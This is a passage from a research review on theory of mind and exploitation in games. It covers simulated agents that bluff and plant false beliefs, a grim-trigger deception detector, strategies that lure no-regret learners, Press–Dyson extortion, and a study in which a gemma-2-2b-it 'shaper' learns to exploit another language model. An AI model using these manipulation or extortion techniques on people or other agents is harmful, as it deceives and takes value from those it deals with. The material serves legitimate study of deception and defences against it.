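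A second-order column player expects the bluff. When it sees the row player choose bottom, it infers game 1 and plays right, which wins it 2 a round. The first-order row player can't model an opponent that anticipates its bluff, so it attributes the unexpected choices to noise and keeps losing, even though it exploits a shallower column player.

Bluffing and suspicion can also appear in trade. Alon, Schulz and colleagues, in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer whose choices tell a seller what the buyer wants. Buyers that reasoned more deeply showed interest in an item they didn't want, so that the seller would offer the one they did want at a lower price. The agents came to distort their own signals and distrust each other's only by maximising reward with a recursive model of the other side, though nobody had programmed them to lie.

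### Noticing that something is wrong

A shallow agent can't work out what a deeper partner is doing, but it can notice that the partner doesn't behave like any kind of partner it knows. Alon and colleagues compare this to a parasite that gets into an ant colony by looking like an ant, but is exposed when it eats instead of working.

The improved receiver runs two checks after every offer for each kind of sender it models. First, it simulates 200 sequences of offers from that kind of sender, compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the results with the compressed sequence of real offers. A sender that keeps offering 0.1 produces a sequence that shrinks far more than a random one would. Second, the receiver compares its total earnings with the range expected from that kind of sender. It permanently rules out any kind that fails either check.

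When no kind of partner is left to consider, the receiver stops trying to predict its partner and rejects every offer until the game ends. Game theorists call this unforgiving punishment a grim trigger. It hurts the receiver too, but a sender that reasons deeply enough to simulate the receiver, and so to mislead it, can also foresee the punishment and has a reason to avoid triggering it.

In the ultimatum game, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to do so more convincingly, by varying its offers and letting the receiver earn a plausible total. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%, which still leaves a wide gap. For instance, if the sender had been earning nine times as much as the receiver, a 40% cut would leave it earning more than five times as much.

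A smaller payoff gap doesn't always mean the receiver is better off. Against the sender with a minimum of 0.1, most settings of the two checks raised the receiver's payoff above 0.1 a round, and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. The sender with a minimum of 0.5 soon ran out of offers that were both profitable and plausible and set off the punishment early, and the receiver usually ended up with less than 0.1. The gap narrowed in those cases mainly because the sender lost even more.

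The checks also hurt the receiver when the sender really is random. Even lenient settings reduced the receiver's payoff from 0.5 a round to about 0.4, and with strict settings the receiver almost always broke off the game by mistake. At best, then, the receiver gains about 0.1 a round from the checks when the sender is a deceiver and loses about 0.1 a round when the sender is random. On those rough figures, the checks are worth using only if at least half the partners who look random are deceivers.

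The defence worked better in the constant-sum game, where Alon and colleagues gave it to the first-order row player that had been losing to a second-order opponent. The payoffs were hidden, so only the check on behaviour could trigger the defence. The row player then switched to the row with the better worst case. In game 1 that is top, where the worst payoff is 0, compared with -2 for bottom. The opponent's best reply was middle, which gave both players 0. This closed the gap between their payoffs and raised the victim's by 2 points a round.

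The difference is in how each victim can protect itself. The row player has a safe move that doesn't depend on any belief about its opponent, and it loses nothing by playing that move once the bluff has failed. The receiver in the ultimatum game can protect itself only by destroying money it would have shared.

### What the deceiver has to know

The deeper agents in these simulations know an unusual amount about their victims. The sender knows which kinds of partner the receiver considers, how it updates its beliefs and how noisy its choices are, so it can plan all 12 rounds using what is in effect a copy of the receiver. Alon and colleagues suggest that language models with a strong theory of mind might manipulate people if they stood to benefit. However, the simulated agents are small planning programs that never have to discover how their partners think.

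An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), discusses how a deceiver could get such knowledge. If the victim is a neural network and the deceiver can see its weights, the deceiver can design an input that produces the response it wants. Otherwise it has to learn from experience how the victim responds. That takes many interactions, during which the victim must not change its behaviour or become suspicious.

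In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) paired agents of reasoning orders zero to four in every combination for 512 rounds, and repeated each pairing 500 times. Zero-order agents learn how often the opponent picks each option and respond to that. Higher-order agents try to work out how the opponent is learning, and from second order upwards they also have to work out which lower order they are facing.

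One of the two games was hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. Agents of every order beat agents of all lower orders. When a first-order agent played a zero-order one, the first-order agent predicted its opponent's choices very well, while the zero-order agent's predictions were nearly always wrong. The game is constant-sum, so the shallower agents' losses count as harm, and the pattern of predictions shows targeting. This is exploitation in the full sense, and the deeper agent doesn't need to know its opponent's order in advance.

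However, the winnings shrank as the difference in order grew. A fourth-order agent won less from a zero-order agent than a first-order agent did. The first-order agent assumes from the start that its opponent is zero-order, which is correct in this case. The fourth-order agent has to work out from its opponent's choices which of four possible kinds it is facing, so its predictions are less accurate. Like players in a cognitive hierarchy, these agents allow for all the lower orders, so extra depth doesn't make them lose to a much simpler opponent.

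As in rock-paper-scissors, the weaker player could break even on average by choosing at random. The zero-order agents lost because they tried to predict their opponents and became predictable in the process. "Doomed" is therefore too strong for games like this one, though a weaker agent has no reason to settle for random play unless it knows it is outmatched.

### When both sides need to agree

Deception also requires a conflict of interest. If two agents share a goal, the deeper one has no reason to mislead the other and may use its better model to help. Devaine and colleagues' second game mixed shared and conflicting interests. It had the same structure as the problem of the two colleagues who want to meet but prefer different offices.

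Here pairs of zero-order agents failed to coordinate, and so did pairs of first-order agents. Pairs of unequal order did much better, so zero-order and first-order agents benefited from having a deeper partner rather than one of the same order. First-order agents with deeper partners earned the most. Beyond second order, additional depth made no difference.

Two second-order agents also managed to coordinate. Each wrongly assumes that the other is less sophisticated, but one decides that its partner is zero-order and the other that its partner is first-order. They then behave like an unequal pair, and one of them gives way. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, equally deep agents nearly always judged each other to be of the highest order they could represent.

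Devaine and colleagues also let the more successful types spread through a population. Only fourth-order agents remained in the purely competitive game, while a mixture of first-order and second-order agents remained in the pure coordination game.

These results apply to coordination games, where neither player gains by betraying a partner who is about to cooperate. Devaine and colleagues note that their agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever their order. A shallow agent is safe with a deeper one only when the game rewards both for agreeing.

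Negotiation lies between the two cases, since both sides want a deal but each wants the better share. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, simulated it with Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips they need to reach their goals. First-order theory of mind helped agents offer better trades. Second-order agents did better still, because they considered the competing offers others might make. Beyond second order, the returns diminished. The results agreed with earlier ones from more abstract games. The same group had studied such games in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), which matched agents of different orders against each other in four competitive games.

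The value of each additional order of theory of mind depends on what the negotiators know. In *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), when negotiators didn't know each other's goals, first-order theory of mind helped only a little, while second-order theory of mind helped a great deal. A second-order agent can consider what its partner will infer from its offers, so it can use them to communicate what it needs. The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game uses the same ability to plant a false belief, but here it helps the partner understand the agent's actual needs. The partner can then propose trades that suit both sides, so this advantage needn't come at the partner's expense. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) argues that higher orders are most valuable when it is hard to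 foresee how a negotiation will go.

### Victims who start to think harder

The argument that shallow agents are bound to be exploited also depends on them staying shallow. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a victim that suspects its partner might start reasoning more deeply, but warn that this could become a resource-intensive arms race. A deceiver that knew how its victim was learning could also try to manipulate that learning.

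A victim may reason shallowly only because it believes that others do, which Devaine and colleagues note is possible for their agents. Such a victim could revise that belief after a few bad rounds and start to reason more deeply. The depth-limit argument would still hold at any given moment, but the deceiver would have to stay ahead of a victim that was catching up. An agent that has reached the limit of its ability can't reason more deeply and must rely on alarms and safe moves.

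*Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) reports that too much theory of mind can produce something like paranoia, in which an agent sees intentions that aren't there. For example, a receiver would be making this mistake if it rejected every offer from a sender that chose its offers at random, because it suspected a hidden motive.

People seem to adjust how deeply they reason to match their partner. In the 2017 study, de Weerd and colleagues also had human participants negotiate with simulated agents of different orders. The participants used second-order theory of mind without prompting when their trading partner was capable of it too.

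## How a strategic player can exploit a learning rule

An agent may adapt without modelling its partner, by repeating what has worked well and dropping what hasn't. A partner who knows this can choose a strategy that exploits the rule. The partner doesn't have to create a false belief, as the deceivers in the ultimatum game did, and in some cases it can fix its strategy in advance and ignore what the agent does after that.

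### Teaching a learner

A chain of shops that faces a new local rival every month might undercut the first few at a loss, so that later rivals see what happened and stay away. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated experience-weighted attraction learning and strategic teaching in repeated games*, call this strategic teaching. Their model has two kinds of player. Adaptive players respond only to their own experience and ignore what others stand to gain. Sophisticated players know that some of the others are adaptive, and will accept a loss now to change what those players do later. They report that the model described and predicted people's choices better than one in which everybody was adaptive.

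*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) reports weaker support from a further test of the teaching model. Across 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions, in which people played eight-round supergames, the model fitted only modestly better than an equilibrium model with noisy choices.

Teaching can benefit the learner as well as the teacher. Suppose a shop earns 2 from selling a good product and 3 from selling a poor one. Customers gain 1 from a good product, lose 1 from a poor one, and can't tell which is which before they buy. In a single sale the shop does best by selling the poor product, so customers stay away and nobody gains anything. If the shop sells good products for long enough that customers learn to buy, it earns 2 a sale and they gain 1.

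Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, worked out how much a reputation like this is worth to a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who care only about the present. The opponents think it possible, however unlikely, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to be committed to. If that player is patient enough, it earns at least about as much in any Nash equilibrium as it would if it really were committed. This is because, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* explain, if the player keeps taking that action, its opponents eventually come to expect it and best-respond. The argument requires one side to be much more patient than the other. When two equally patient players both try to build a reputation for toughness, the game can become a war of attrition.

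### The Stackelberg value

A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can secure by committing first. The leader announces a strategy, which may include random choices, and the follower best-responds to it. In the shop example, committing to sell only good products earns the shop 2 a sale. Committing to sell the good product just over half the time earns it almost 2.5, because customers still gain very slightly by buying. The shop's Stackelberg value is 2.5, the limit its earnings approach as the share of good products falls toward half.

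In the Hawk-Dove game described earlier, the leader does best by committing to hawk and refusing to change course, which secures the whole prize of 4. A level-1 player got the same result by not thinking about its opponent.

### Learning without regret

Computer scientists often judge learning rules by their regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, if the other players had made the same moves. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other players do. A common example is exponential weights, which makes an action more likely the more it has earned, or would have earned, so far.

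A no-regret learner has to choose partly at random. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a learner that always picks the action with the best record. An opponent who can predict each choice can make every one wrong. The learner then earns nothing, although sticking to either of its two actions would have succeeded about half the time. The zero-order agents that lost at hide-and-seek in the simulations by Devaine and colleagues were vulnerable in much the same way.

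*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a planner facing a no-regret learner can always secure almost its Stackelberg value per round. The planner takes the strategy it would have committed to, adjusts it slightly so that the learner has only one best response, and repeats it until the learner has found that response. The planner doesn't need to know which no-regret rule the learner uses.

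In a constant-sum game, the planner can't get more than its Stackelberg value, which equals the payoff from ordinary equilibrium play. So in the long run, a no-regret learner is safe in the games where a payoff gap would most clearly mean harm. Deng and colleagues also proved that the planner can't beat its Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions. The shop's customers choose only whether to buy, so if they are no-regret learners, no scheme can earn the shop more than 2.5 a round in the long run.

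### Luring a learner

With three actions, a planner can sometimes do much better. The table is adapted from an example by Deng and colleagues. The planner chooses the row and the learner chooses the column, and each cell gives the planner's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner does best with Middle and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the planner an average payoff above 0.

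Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most points so far. The planner plays Top for the first 500 rounds, so the learner settles on Left. By then, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The planner then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within about five rounds and the learner moves to Right, where the planner earns 2 a round. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total is so far behind that it doesn't catch up until the last round. The planner finishes with about 990 points and the learner with about 0.

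The same trick works on any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights and several other standard no-regret rules are mean-based. The learner in the example has no regret in the technical sense, since no single column would have earned it more than 0 over the whole game.

The column learner has still been exploited. An ordinary exponential-weights learner in the planner's place would have drifted towards Bottom, where its payoff is never lower than at Top. The column learner would then have settled on Middle and earned close to 1 a round, whereas it earns nothing against the planner. The planner's gain comes entirely from steering the column learner's choices.

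*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) found the same weakness in trade. In one of its examples, with the amounts converted to dollars, a seller offers the same buyer one item each round. The item is worth $25 to the buyer in half the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in the rest. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of $25 a round.

Instead, the seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges $100 for it in the second half. The buyer keeps a separate record for each of its three values. When the item is worth $50, the buyer gains $50 a round in the first half and loses $50 a round in the second. The total stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps paying $100 for something worth $50. When the item is worth $25, the buyer stops buying two-thirds of the way through the game. The seller's average revenue is about $33 a round.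 The buyer's average gain is $12.50, compared with $25 if the price had been fixed at $25.

The seller can raise its revenue to almost $50, the item's average value, by offering more options, which leaves the buyer with almost nothing. The seller gains less if the buyer never considers bidding more than the item is worth to it. One auction that can exploit such a buyer brings in about $29 a round.

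A buyer who doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether high prices are permanent or temporary. Braverman and colleagues point out that only someone who knows the plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying too much.

### Learners that resist

The learner in the table could have protected itself by checking, for each action it chose, whether another action would have done better in those same rounds. In the roughly 495 rounds when it chose Right, Middle would have earned it about 495 more points. This is its swap regret, the most it could have gained by replacing each action with one fixed alternative in every round where it chose that action. Under a no-swap-regret rule, swap regret per round also shrinks towards zero.

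Hartline explains that the lure fails against such a rule because the learner keeps a separate record for each action it takes. When it moves to Right, it starts collecting new evidence. Middle looks better almost at once, because its bad results from the first half are in a different record.

Deng and colleagues proved that no planner can earn more than its Stackelberg value from a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, that action must be close to the best response to the planner's average behaviour in each group, or the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. The planner therefore does no better in any group than if it had committed to that average behaviour, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The planner may as well play the same strategy every round, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024)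 notes. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without the no-swap-regret property, there is some game in which a planner can do significantly better than its Stackelberg value.

The protection can take a long time to work, especially when the learner has little at stake. In an example from Hartline, the planner gets 1 if the learner picks Left and 0 if it picks Right, and the learner slightly prefers Right. If the learner gains only 0.01 by picking Right, a learner whose regret is still 0.005 a round may be picking Left half the time, which gives the planner an average of 0.5 a round instead of 0. Hartline also notes that stronger conditions are needed in games with private information or sequential moves.

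A more basic limit is that these rules only cap the planner's payoff at its Stackelberg value, which can be most of the total payoff available. In Hawk-Dove, a planner that always plays hawk teaches even a no-swap-regret learner to play dove, and the learner gets nothing. Against another learner like itself, it would have had an even chance of being the hawk. Players can therefore have a reason to stop learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player who abandons a no-swap-regret rule can secure its Stackelberg value while the other player keeps learning. So when two such learners meet, neither has a reason to switch only if both already earn close to their Stackelberg values, which is impossible in Hawk-Dove because they can't both get 4.

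The planner can end up with less than its Stackelberg value when it faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners. But being in a group doesn't necessarily protect the learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers who use pricing algorithms in the same online marketplace, where the owner has more data than any of them. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may still gain by manipulating the group.

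Collina and colleagues designed a set of rules that protects the group. The sellers don't need to know how the owner makes money, and they don't need to share random numbers, which competitors may be unwilling or forbidden to do. But they must all follow the rules, which require them to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No known method does that quickly for games in general. Collina and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any fast way to protect the group while keeping regret low would also be a fast way to find Nash equilibria. In a large market, full protection may therefore require more computation than a weaker agent can do.

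### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A planner can also exploit a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and here its strategy can be very simple. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, use the usual payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. One of their extortionate strategies looks only at the previous round:

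| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These probabilities force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does:

extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times the partner's. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor, and they call the wider family zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in the proof. The partner can't alter this ratio by remembering more of the game or by changing its behaviour quickly.

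If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4. The extortioner then earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 a round, and the partner earns (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 a round. So a partner that cares only about its own payoff does best by always cooperating, even though this gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would.

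The extortioner clearly earns more than its partner, but whether the partner is harmed depends on how it would have done against another player of its own kind. If the two would have cooperated, earning 3 each, the partner does worse by meeting an extortioner, but if they would have ended up defecting, earning 1 each, it does better.

The extortioner doesn't have to model this particular partner. Press and Dyson suggest that if the partner simply adjusts its play towards higher payoffs, the extortioner can set its strategy and "go to lunch". Theory of mind matters more for the partner. A partner who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. The game then becomes an ultimatum game. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner really has stopped adjusting its strategy.

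When two extortioners play each other, both get only 1, because each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, and both demands can be met only if neither gains anything. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). They argued that extortion defeats itself if it spreads, because extortioners increasingly meet each other. In the same discussion, Press suggested that two players who both understand the strategies could avoid this outcome. Each can fix the other's score anywhere between 1 and 3, so they can agree to give each other 3 and punish any breach.

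### When people meet extortioners

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested the theory on 60 people. Each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without being told what kind of opponent it was. Half faced extortionate programs, and the rest faced generous ones, which also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than their partner. In both cases, people would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

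The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played. The strong version made about 19 cents a round and its partners about 13. But people cooperated only 34% of the time with extortionate programs, compared with 68% with generous ones. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. By the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all.

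This refusal cost both sides money. Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round, and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues think concern for fairness is a more likely reason for the refusal than a lack of time to learn that cooperating earned people more, since people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

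Extortion worked better when the extortioner had more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, all the players were people, and in one treatment some of them could have their partners replaced. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while those who didn't extort and their partners each earned 22.1, so extortion lowered the partners' earnings as well as creating a payoff gap. Without such an advantage, extortion between people often fails. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*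 reports that extortioners earned more than their partners but less than generous players, until a €10 bonus for competitiveness made up the difference.

### Shaping how another agent learns

In the work on extortion, a person designs the strategy, but researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have tried to get agents to discover such strategies themselves. They call this opponent shaping. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent accounts for how its behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. But LOLA assumes that the agent knows its opponent's learning rule, and it looks only one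 learning step ahead. Later methods let the agent learn by trial and error how its opponent changes over many games.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these later methods to language models. Both players were copies of the same small model, gemma-2-2b-it, and they played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. One player, the ordinary learner, updated after each game to earn more in the next. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five games, so its training rewarded it for what it earned while the ordinary learner was changing. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

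| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average payoffs per round after training. Matching pennies is a constant-sum game, and chicken resembles Hawk-Dove. The results in the first three games meet all three tests for exploitation. The shaper earned more than the learner, and the learner earned less than it would have with another ordinary learner. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect, so the gain came from training the shaper against a partner that was also learning.

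In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each is safer hunting a hare alone. In this game, the shaper taught its partner to cooperate, and each earned about three times as much as ordinary learners do when they play each other. A shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also raised its partner's payoff from 1.00 to 2.86.

The exploited learner earned less than a no-regret learner is guaranteed. It could have earned at least 1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and in matching pennies a no-regret learner would have averaged about 0. The results therefore show how badly one training method can fail, but not that every learning agent would do as badly. Garcia Segura and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one small model, which answered with single words and couldn't negotiate. Because both players were the same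 model, the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would be better at shaping or harder to shape.

### Foresight, commitment and depth

Strategic teaching requires the teacher to think about how the learner will respond, but one step of this reasoning is enough against a learner that doesn't model anyone. After that, the teacher gains more from knowing the learning rule, calculating many rounds ahead and accepting early losses than from deeper reasoning about the learner. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) argues that computing the best plan can be intractable, so even a very capable teacher may not find it.

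Commitment may require no reasoning about the other player. Hartline observes that a seller who deliberately commits to a high price looks exactly like an ignorant one who happens to post it, so a learner will adapt to both in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner that is quickest to find its own best response is also the quickest to give in to an extortioner. According to Hilbe and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that extortion succeeds only if the extortioner sticks to its strategy or changes it more slowly than its partner.

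In the level-k model, a more sophisticated player best-responds to a better forecast of what the other player will do. But best-responding to a partner that has already committed to a strategy puts a player in the weaker position, which is awkward for the prediction that more sophisticated players exploit less sophisticated ones. Suppose a simple selling program never accepts less than $50 for an item that cost its owner $20, and a more capable buying agent values the item at $60. If the buyer learns this rule and best-responds, it pays $50, and the simpler program gets $30 of the $40 gain from the trade. Refusing to pay $50 could get the buyer a better price only if someone on the seller's side notices the lost sales and changes the rule.

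## Laboratory experiments with people in competitive games

Experimenters can't set how deeply people reason, as designers can with simulated agents. They instead sort people by something measurable, such as a test score or practice at the game, and see who earns more when unequal players play each other.

### Ability in a repeated guessing game

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test, which has 60 questions about completing visual patterns. They divided each session's students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, then formed 75 groups of three higher scorers, 75 groups of three lower scorers and 110 groups of three that mixed the two.

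Each group then played ten rounds of the guessing game. The target was 70% of the group's average, and whoever came closest won $6, or split it if there was a tie. After every round the students saw all three numbers. They also knew whether each opponent had scored in the top or bottom half on the test.

The fixed prize makes this a constant-sum game. Members of a matched group earn an average of $2 each per round, however badly they play, so a payoff gap in a mixed group means that the lower earners do worse than they would in a matched group. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2020) found that people with lower IQs earned more in mixed groups than among themselves.

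In the mixed groups, higher scorers earned $3.56 more than lower scorers over the ten rounds, a gap of about a fifth. These groups had equal numbers of each, so higher scorers averaged about $21.80 and lower scorers about $18.20. Both types averaged $20 in the matched groups, so lower scorers were about $1.80 worse off in the mixed groups.

The earnings gap between the more and less able halves took time to appear. In the first round, the two halves chose almost the same numbers (42.9 and 43.6 on average), and their earnings in the mixed groups differed by only 11 cents, which could easily be chance. The difference averaged 44 cents a round over the last five rounds and reached 79 cents in the final one. Level-k models were built to explain first moves, and an experiment limited to first moves would have shown no clear advantage for the more able.

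Higher scorers also got closer to equilibrium when they played each other. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29% of cases in groups of higher scorers, 15% in mixed groups and 13% in groups of lower scorers. Mixed groups behaved much more like groups of lower scorers, and in such a group, choosing the equilibrium number, 0, right away can be a mistake. If the other two players choose 10 and 12, a player who chooses 0 brings the target to about 5.1 and narrowly loses to the player who chose 10, but a player who chooses 5 wins.

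### Where the advantage came from

In mixed groups, higher scorers chose numbers that were on average only 0.4 lower than those of lower scorers, so they didn't win just by choosing lower numbers. To find out what they did differently, Gill and Prowse fitted a level-k model of learning to the choices. In this model, a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round, and a player at any higher level chooses 70% of what a player one level below would choose. Some players move up one level during the game.

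| Students | Groups | Average level | Share who moved up a level | Money left on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | Matched | 1.97 | 63% | $4.59 |
| Higher-scoring | Mixed | 1.76 | 60% | $4.61 |
| Lower-scoring | Matched | 1.63 | 66% | $5.75 |
| Lower-scoring | Mixed | 1.52 | 28% | $7.75 |

The last column shows how much more the students would have earned over rounds 2 to 10 if they had played like the most successful type in the model.

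Higher scorers reasoned more deeply when they faced more opponents of their own ability. Lower scorers' depth of reasoning didn't change significantly with their opponents' ability. This looks like evidence that the higher scorers targeted their play to their opponents.

But the adjustment doesn't explain why the higher scorers earned more. In the model, players at levels 3 and 4 earned the most in every kind of group. A higher scorer in a mixed group would have earned about $14.75 over rounds 2 to 10 at level 1, $21.22 at level 2 and $24.27 at level 3. The higher scorers averaged less than level 2, so most of them would have gained by reasoning further, but they reasoned less far when their opponents were weaker.

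Winning this game depends on predicting the other players, so the experiment can't fully separate targeting weaker opponents from general skill. Still, a student who ignored everyone's test scores and took three steps down from the last average in every round would have earned more than the typical higher scorer. The higher scorers' advantage seems to have come mostly from using a better rule against everyone, and little from tailoring their play to weaker opponents.

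The lower scorers' results also depended on whether they kept learning. In groups of their own, they were as likely as higher scorers to move up a level, but in mixed groups less than half as many did. When Gill and Prowse removed this kind of learning from the model, it could no longer reproduce the widening gap in earnings. They suggest that losing to more able opponents may have discouraged the lower scorers, though they have no direct evidence for this. If they are right, the stronger players caused part of the harm just by winning, because the weaker players then gave up on improving.

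Gill and Prowse also gave personality questionnaires to 270 of the students, all in matched groups. Students who were more agreeable and emotionally stable earned more. An increase of one standard deviation in a combined measure of these two traits was worth 13 cents a round, compared with 11 cents for the same increase in test score. Gill and Prowse cite evidence that agreeable people tend to have better theory of mind, which may help explain why they do well in a contest.

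### Experienced players and newcomers

*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) provides a clearer case of targeting, in which trained players took a risk that made sense only against a weak opponent. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The player who moves second can always win by making each pair of moves add up to four, for example by taking three items after the first player takes one.

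Before the game, both players say whether they want to move first or second, and the computer grants the wish of one of them, chosen at random. Winning after moving second earns 200 points, winning after moving first earns 500, and losing earns 50. Moving second is the safe choice. Moving first earns more only if the opponent makes a mistake, and it has the higher average payoff if the chance of a mistake is more than one in three.

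Rampal trained 74 students for 12 rounds. By the end, only 3% asked to move first. Then 80 newcomers joined them for eight more rounds, with a new opponent each time. Everyone knew whether their opponent was trained. The trained players asked to move first significantly more often against newcomers than against each other. In all 15 cases where a trained player moved first and an opponent's mistake then gave them a winning position, the trained player won.

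In another experiment, with 102 different students and 13 items, the trained players didn't know who was new and saw only how their opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer that played perfectly. They were more likely to take the risk against someone who had lost, so they could recognise a weak opponent from behaviour alone.

In the first two rounds with newcomers, trained players facing a newcomer averaged 216 points when they took the risk of moving first and 194 when they moved second. After that, moving second earned more points because the newcomers were learning, and the trained players gradually stopped moving first.

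This is clear evidence of targeting, but the gamble of moving first gave newcomers a better chance than the safe strategy of moving second, which a trained player could use without knowing anything about them. A trained player who moved second almost always won, which left the newcomer with 50 points. When the trained player moved first, a newcomer who made no mistakes got 200. The trained players' average of 216 points from moving first implies that newcomers lost about 37% of these games, so the newcomers would have averaged about 145 points. Both players could gain from the gamble because they share 550 points if the first player wins and only 250 if the second does.

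Level-k models also do not quite describe the trained players' advantage. Players made fewer mistakes as the game neared its end and fewer moves were left to think through. Rampal found that a model of limited foresight, in which people differ in how many moves ahead they can see, fitted the choices better than level-k models. Seeing further ahead in a game is different from thinking further about another person's reasoning, though a player who knows an opponent has short foresight can use both.

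### Playing against algorithms

Researchers can more easily see how people respond to opponents whose sophistication is known. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 students in Trento play 100 rounds against each of two learning algorithms. The simpler algorithm tracked how often the student had chosen each option and responded to that. The more sophisticated one also accounted for how its own choices were changing the student's behaviour.

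Each player had two options, and both roles had the same average payoff in equilibrium, but one role was easier to play. Players in the easy role should choose their option with the biggest possible prize two-thirds of the time, while those in the hard role should choose theirs only one-third of the time, so they have to resist a tempting choice.

Students in the easy role earned more against the simple algorithm than against the sophisticated one, but in the hard role it made no difference which algorithm they faced. Students could therefore take advantage of a less sophisticated opponent only in the easy role.

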